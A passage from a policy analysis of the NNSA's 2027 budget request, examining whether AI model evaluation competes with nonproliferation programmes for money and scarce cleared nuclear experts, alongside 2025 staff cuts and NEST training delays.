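If AI work is taking money from nonproliferation within the account, the most likely recipient is Nuclear Threat Science, whose tasks include assessing AI models. Its budget would rise by $52.1 million. Even if the whole increase went to AI, it would equal about 27% of the $194.2 million cut to nonproliferation.

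That figure is a generous upper limit. It holds only if all the new money goes to AI and would otherwise have gone to nonproliferation. If AI received a fifth of the increase, a share chosen only for illustration, the sum would be $10.4 million, or about 5% of the nonproliferation cut. The other roughly $100 million of new counterterrorism money goes to the rest of that programme, which includes the emergency teams.

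Nonproliferation budgets would probably have been much the same without the AI work. The President had already asked for less nonproliferation money in 2026. The plutonium cuts, which total $78.0 million including the construction project, follow from an executive order about nuclear energy. The House had tried to cut the account by 17% before the Genesis Mission existed. Officials may have taken a few million dollars from the anti-smuggling programme for AI evaluation, but nothing published shows this, and the cuts are far too large for it to be the main cause.

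Weapons Activities is a much bigger competitor for funding, with a proposed increase 36 times the size of the nonproliferation cut. But only part of that increase can be for AI. Almost half, $3.46 billion, would go to Production Modernization, which builds and equips factories for plutonium, uranium, tritium and other weapon parts. Another $1.41 billion would go to running and repairing buildings and other infrastructure. The research and engineering programme, which includes the weapons laboratories' supercomputing, would gain $1.26 billion, but it also pays for fusion experiments, weapon design and testing new materials.

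The 35% figure also overstates the increase somewhat, because the budget law of July 2025 gave Weapons Activities an extra $3.885 billion, most of which the NNSA expects to commit during 2026. If all of that money is counted toward 2026, the 2027 request is an increase of about 13%.

### Which accounts pay for AI

AI spending is spread across several accounts, usually as part of broader programmes. The NNSA's Weapons Activities account pays for supercomputers and for AI in warhead work. Its nonproliferation account pays for detection tools through the nonproliferation programmes and for evaluating frontier models through the counterterrorism programme. Most of the money for the Genesis Mission, including the $1.2 billion request for AI and quantum computing, is outside both accounts.

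The main budget tables do not list AI separately in either NNSA account. The clearest exception is the NNSA's $115 million for AI from the July 2025 budget law, which was 3% of the extra weapons money. For the regular 2027 budget, an outsider can calculate upper limits on AI's share, like the 27% above, but not the actual figure.

The budget line for detecting secret weapons programmes shows why a figure would be useful. It would fall by $3.8 million, or 1%. The department calls this "no major change", but also wants the programme to build a system for managing its data and training AI models on it. If prices rose by a hypothetical 2.5%, the programme would need $7.5 million more to keep doing the same work. Together with the cut, that would leave it about $11 million short before it paid for any new AI work. The AI work might then displace other nonproliferation work, such as research on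 sensors or field experiments.

AI could also reduce the budget if officials come to believe that it lets a programme manage with less. The anti-smuggling programme is adding machine learning partly to lower its costs. The department does not give these savings as a reason for the $44.9 million cut, and they would have to be very large to cover it.

Congress has mainly been interested in AI for weapons work. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a briefing on how the NNSA uses AI in weapon design, according to the Congressional Research Service. House appropriators made a request closer to AI safety, encouraging the NNSA to share what the laboratories know about tamper-resistant hardware with companies that make AI chips. Such hardware could make it harder to steal or sabotage an advanced model, but the encouragement, made in a committee report, does not provide any funding.

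### What Congress has done

Congress was still divided over the account in November 2026. Both armed services committees would authorise the $2.39 billion the President requested. But the House Appropriations Committee, which drafts the bill that provides the money, approved only $2.08 billion in May. That is $304.75 million, or 13%, below the request. The committee's Democrats call it a 12% cut because they compare it with 2026 funding.

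The committee's majority said the cuts were meant to reduce other countries' long-term dependence on the United States and to focus Global Material Security on the work most important to national security. In the House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), supporters say the bill would strengthen national security through a modern nuclear arsenal. The Democrats argue that the nonproliferation cut "leaves Americans more vulnerable to nuclear threats". Senators questioned the NNSA in April about its cuts to nonproliferation funding and staff.

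Both sides are partly right. A partner that can maintain its own detectors should do so, and a programme that never hands work over to its partners will keep growing. But the House committee would cut the account by $282 million from its 2026 level, more than twice what the administration wants to cut from Global Material Security, without showing that partners are ready to fill the gap. The critics treat the account's total as a measure of safety, but the President's request would keep that total almost level while cutting nonproliferation by a tenth.

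In the defence section of the House bill, nonproliferation competes with warheads, naval reactors and the department's other defence work for a fixed total of $35 billion. The committee would give Weapons Activities $22.07 billion of this, $1.69 billion more than in 2026. That is far less than the President wants, partly because the committee noticed that the weapons programmes still had $2.61 billion not committed to any contract. The administration cites leftover money as a reason to cut nonproliferation, but it requested 35% more for the weapons programmes despite their leftover money.

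The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on November 12. Defense Daily reported that the bill would give the NNSA more than the House bill would. A larger total for the agency does not guarantee more money for nonproliferation. Five days later, the committee's chair had not said when or whether the committee would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

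The stopgap law keeps funding largely at 2026 levels until December 11, so the proposed cuts have not taken effect. The final cut may be smaller than the lowest figure implies, since the previous year's House bill proposed a 17% cut and the final law made a 1% cut. Representative Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican, said in October that he expected the energy and water bill to pass before the stopgap expires.

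## The specialists both kinds of work need

AI and nonproliferation work mostly have separate budget lines, but the same physicist can work on both. Few people can tell whether an AI model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, and the NNSA also needs those people for emergencies, forensics and intelligence. Its plans for 2027 would increase most of these demands at once. The budget documents mention some postponed work but do not cite AI as the cause, and the weapons programme probably competes more than AI does for the same people.

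### Who can judge an answer

Suppose a model outputs instructions for making a metal part for a nuclear device. A warhead designer can tell whether the part would work, and a materials scientist can tell whether the metal would crack. A threat-device analyst, who studies improvised and stolen weapons, can tell whether a badly made version might still work. Each may notice a danger that the others miss, so a good evaluation needs cleared experts from several fields.

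These people already have other duties. The Department of Energy wants to use weapons expertise in 2027 for:

- the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), which sends scientists and technicians to deal with suspected devices and radiation accidents;
- nuclear forensics, in which experts would work backwards from the debris of an explosion to the design of the device;
- assessments of foreign nuclear threats for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

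Working out a device's design from debris is similar to evaluating an AI model, since both require judging from incomplete information whether a device would work.

None of these tasks is nonproliferation work, so an AI project that borrows a weapon designer affects nonproliferation only indirectly. Testing whether a model can help someone run centrifuges, however, takes centrifuge specialists, who also review export licences and model foreign enrichment plants. AI may matter most for making weapons-usable material, so better tests would probably take more time from nonproliferation staff than tests of bomb design do.

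### Knowledge lost since the Cold War

The department says the United States no longer has "a large cadre" of laboratory staff with hands-on experience of sensitive fuel-cycle processes or of developing and testing weapons. It gives this as the reason for its Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, whose funding Congress increased from $124.9 million in 2025 to $162.0 million in 2026.

The programme builds places where people can practise. One lets staff learn to operate enrichment technology in realistic conditions. Another will use working equipment to teach uranium conversion, the chemistry that prepares uranium for enrichment. It is also meant to record what older specialists know "before the permanent loss of critical expertise". A third will make uranium components on a small scale. The programme also plans to recruit a fourth cohort of future technical leaders.

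This training could also help AI evaluation. Someone who has operated a centrifuge can recognise advice that sounds right but would fail in practice, while someone who has only read textbooks may not. Nonproliferation funding for this training may therefore add to AI safety capacity, if the trainees have time for both kinds of work.

The supply of younger scientists is less secure. The Academic Programs line in the National Nuclear Security Administration's weapons account supports university research and helps bring in technical staff. It received $100 million in 2026, but the agency requests nothing for 2027 and $26 million for 2028. House appropriators told the agency to maintain "a strong pipeline of technical talent", according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise more than the agency requested. The nonproliferation account would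 still fund four university research groups and put $4.5 million towards a graduate fellowship. Cutting university money now would do little harm to AI evaluation in 2027, but it could leave fewer candidates in the early 2030s.

### The federal staff cuts of 2025

The 2025 cuts fell on federal employees, but most of the specialists who could evaluate AI models work for contractors. The contractors employ about 60,000 people, roughly 30 for every federal post. Federal staff choose projects, release money and check the contractors' work, so losing them can delay a laboratory project even if the laboratory keeps all its physicists.

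Soon after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the government offered federal employees pay and benefits until September 30 if they agreed to resign, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48*. More than 130 NNSA employees accepted, according to a New York Times report reposted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Cuts Reach Key Nuclear Scientists, Bomb Engineers and Safety Experts*. The people who left the agency in those weeks included scientists, engineers, safety experts, accountants and lawyers.

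In February 2025 the administration also dismissed NNSA employees, then rehired people who had been working on nuclear weapons, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress.

By April the government was designating 500 NNSA employees "nonessential". Nuclear News' *Trump’s pick for NNSA administrator testifies before Senate committee* (2025) describes them as a quarter of the staff. Senator Angus King put the share at 20%, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), and asked what the country would gain, since they cost only 0.2% of the agency's budget. The two percentages may differ because separate accounts pay the federal staff who transport weapons or work on naval reactors.

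The last shock of the year was a temporary furlough during the government shutdown that October. The NNSA sent home 1,400 employees, who held about three-quarters of its federal posts. Each week, it lost about as much work as 30 people do in a year. In *Letter to Department of Energy Regarding NNSA Furloughs* (2025), from Rep. Cleaver's office, members of Congress asked how many of the furloughed employees came from each NNSA office. Those figures would show how much of the lost work was on nonproliferation.

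The Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses* gives the number of federal posts in full-time equivalents, where two half-time employees count as one:

| Where the posts are | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1,375 | 1,283 | 1,391 |
| Field offices at the three weapons laboratories | 244 | 219 | 231 |
| Other field offices | 327 | 320 | 336 |
| Overseas posts | 21 | 24 | 34 |
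| Total | 1,967 | 1,846 | 1,992 |

The total fell by 121 posts, or 6%, from 2025 to 2026. The number of people at work probably fell earlier, because those who took the resignation offer could stay on the payroll until the last day of fiscal year 2025. The field offices that supervise the weapons laboratories lost a tenth of their posts, and the Los Alamos office shrank from 85 posts to 73.

The NNSA still fared better than the rest of the Department of Energy. The department as a whole lost 3,050 federal employees in 2025, according to *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

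### Who would be rehired

The department wants 146 more federal posts at the NNSA in 2027, 136 for "nuclear modernization" and ten overseas. The overseas staff may help with nonproliferation, but the department reserves none of the new posts for that work or for AI evaluation. It also plans to use departures and "reductions" to make room for growth in the modernisation programmes. Federal jobs would therefore move towards weapons work, and some could come from nonproliferation offices.

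The published figures combine all headquarters staff, so they don't show how many nonproliferation managers the agency lost. When senators raised those staff cuts in April 2026, Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, blamed the agency's staffing problems on DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to her office's *Senator Murray Presses Administration Officials on Trump Pitch to Bloat War Budget*. If a safeguards project was delayed in 2025 because its federal manager had resigned, the delay was not a case of AI crowding out nonproliferation work.

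Rehiring may be slow. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams told lawmakers that he planned to hire about 100 federal employees (Salem 2026, *NNSA Williams*). FAS doubts that the best former employees will return, and notes that some of the department's job advertisements have stayed open for months. It adds that the 2026 figures include vacant posts, so the agency may have to recruit more people than the planned increase suggests.

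Congress may not fund the growth either. The House committee's bill would keep the budget for federal salaries and expenses at its 2026 level of $525 million. At the department's expected cost per employee, the same salary money would cover about 30 fewer jobs than in 2026.

### Recruiting AI evaluators

The department wants to "develop and retain experts" for AI evaluation but gives no target number. Assuming a laboratory scientist costs $500,000 a year, the $52.1 million increase requested for Nuclear Threat Science would pay for at most about 104 people, and only if none of it went to experiments or equipment. Assuming also that AI evaluation received a fifth of the increase, it could employ about 21.

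Twenty-one people would be only about 0.06 percent of the three weapons laboratories' 35,600 permanent employees, but they could be a large share of those who can judge a weapon design.

Funding could also increase before the labs have hired the new staff. The budget request would raise counterterrorism and counterproliferation funding by about 30% at both labs, adding $29.3 million at Livermore and $26.5 million at Los Alamos. Nonproliferation funding would grow by 2% at Livermore. At Los Alamos it would stay almost level, apart from the plutonium work moving to the weapons programme.

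A manager with new money for counterterrorism posts but no cleared applicants may recruit from the same lab's nonproliferation group. That group's work could then suffer even if its budget stayed the same. AI evaluation could most easily harm nonproliferation in this way, but emergency response and forensics would also be recruiting with the new money.

AI companies could also hire these specialists, which would weaken government testing more than it would strengthen the companies' own. The laboratory would lose someone who can check a model's answers against secret data. At the company, a former designer could judge well which subjects are worrying, but secrecy rules would still prevent them from using that data to check answers.

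Higher pay might help laboratories keep people, but the NNSA has never fully assessed its future workforce costs.

### What 10% of an expert's time costs

The number of posts diverted is a poor measure of the damage. For example, if a laboratory had 40 cleared experts and each spent 10% of the year testing AI models, the testing would take the equivalent of four full-time posts from their other work.

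Only two of the 40 understand how plutonium metal behaves. Between them they normally complete 20 assessments of foreign or seized material a year, and nobody else can do these. The table compares sharing the testing equally with relying heavily on the two metallurgists:

| | Testing shared equally | Testing concentrated on two people |
|---|---|---|
| Each metallurgist's time on AI | 10% | 60% |
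| Each other expert's time on AI | 10% | about 7% |
| Total time on AI | 4 posts | 4 posts |
| Plutonium assessments completed | 18 | 8 |

Both arrangements remove four posts, but the second leaves 12 assessments unfinished instead of two. If 20 more arrive every year, the backlog after two years is 24 rather than four. Hiring four young physicists would replace the lost hours in either case, but under the second arrangement they couldn't reduce the backlog until they had learned plutonium metallurgy, which could take years.

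To reduce the damage, the metallurgists could write a marking guide, have colleagues score the routine answers, and review only the doubtful ones themselves. If this cut AI work to 15% of their time, they would complete 17 assessments. The NNSA did something similar when it gave Anthropic a written list of warning signs for its classifier. But the metallurgists would have to keep revising the guide as models improve.

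Timing can cause trouble even if each of the 40 experts spends an equal 10 per cent of the year, about five weeks, on AI work. This work is a nuisance when it is spread over 12 months. But if a company releases an important model and all the experts spend the same five weeks on it, the laboratory has nobody free for an urgent question about a foreign enrichment plant.

### The training that NEST postponed

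The department says NEST deferred training in fiscal year 2026 and that catching up would restore "full response readiness" around spring 2027. It gives no reason for the deferral. NEST uses the kind of scientists who could test AI models, so it is worth checking whether AI could have been the cause.

AI work is probably not the main reason NEST's training slipped. The NNSA's AI evaluation belongs to Nuclear Threat Science, which received $148.0 million in both 2025 and 2026. NEST's own funding fell by 5% in 2026, from $281.7 million to $268.0 million. The department describes a "heightened operational tempo" for its counterterrorism staff, and NEST helped to protect the 2026 World Cup. Less money and more deployments would be enough to explain the missed training. Some NEST members may also have spent time on AI models, but only records of their hours could show that. Whatever the cause,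 the missed training would not count as lost nonproliferation work, because NEST is an emergency service.

The recovery could slip as well. It depends on raising NEST's funding to $321.4 million in 2027, which Congress has not yet approved.

The department wants to add trained nuclear forensic responders at the laboratories and increase the budget for forensic operations by 32%, to $83.3 million. But it would cut forensic research by 21%, saying it is prioritizing other nonproliferation research. Forensic research helps specialists stay in practice and teach newcomers, so NEST could end up with more responders but fewer ways to keep their skills current.

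AI does not seem to be the reason for this cut either, because the budget line that funds much of the AI research would also shrink slightly.

### Competition from weapons work

Warhead programmes compete for the same experts on a much larger scale. Williams (2026) told Congress that the NNSA would no longer be only a "scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on weapons production. The agency is also requesting $99.8 million for feasibility studies of new weapons, according to FAS. Those studies need weapon designers, who are also among the best judges of what design information an AI model can provide.

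The requested increase for weapons research and engineering is $1.26 billion, 24 times the increase for Nuclear Threat Science. Much of that money would go to equipment and experiments, but even a small part could pay for more specialists than the funding for AI evaluation could.

The department acknowledges that its programmes compete for old buildings and equipment. Its counterterrorism office wants to protect its own work by agreeing on a list of priorities with the NNSA's infrastructure office. The laboratories could make a similar list for their scarcest experts' time, so that managers would know in advance whether a new AI model, a warhead deadline or a suspected centrifuge plant comes first.
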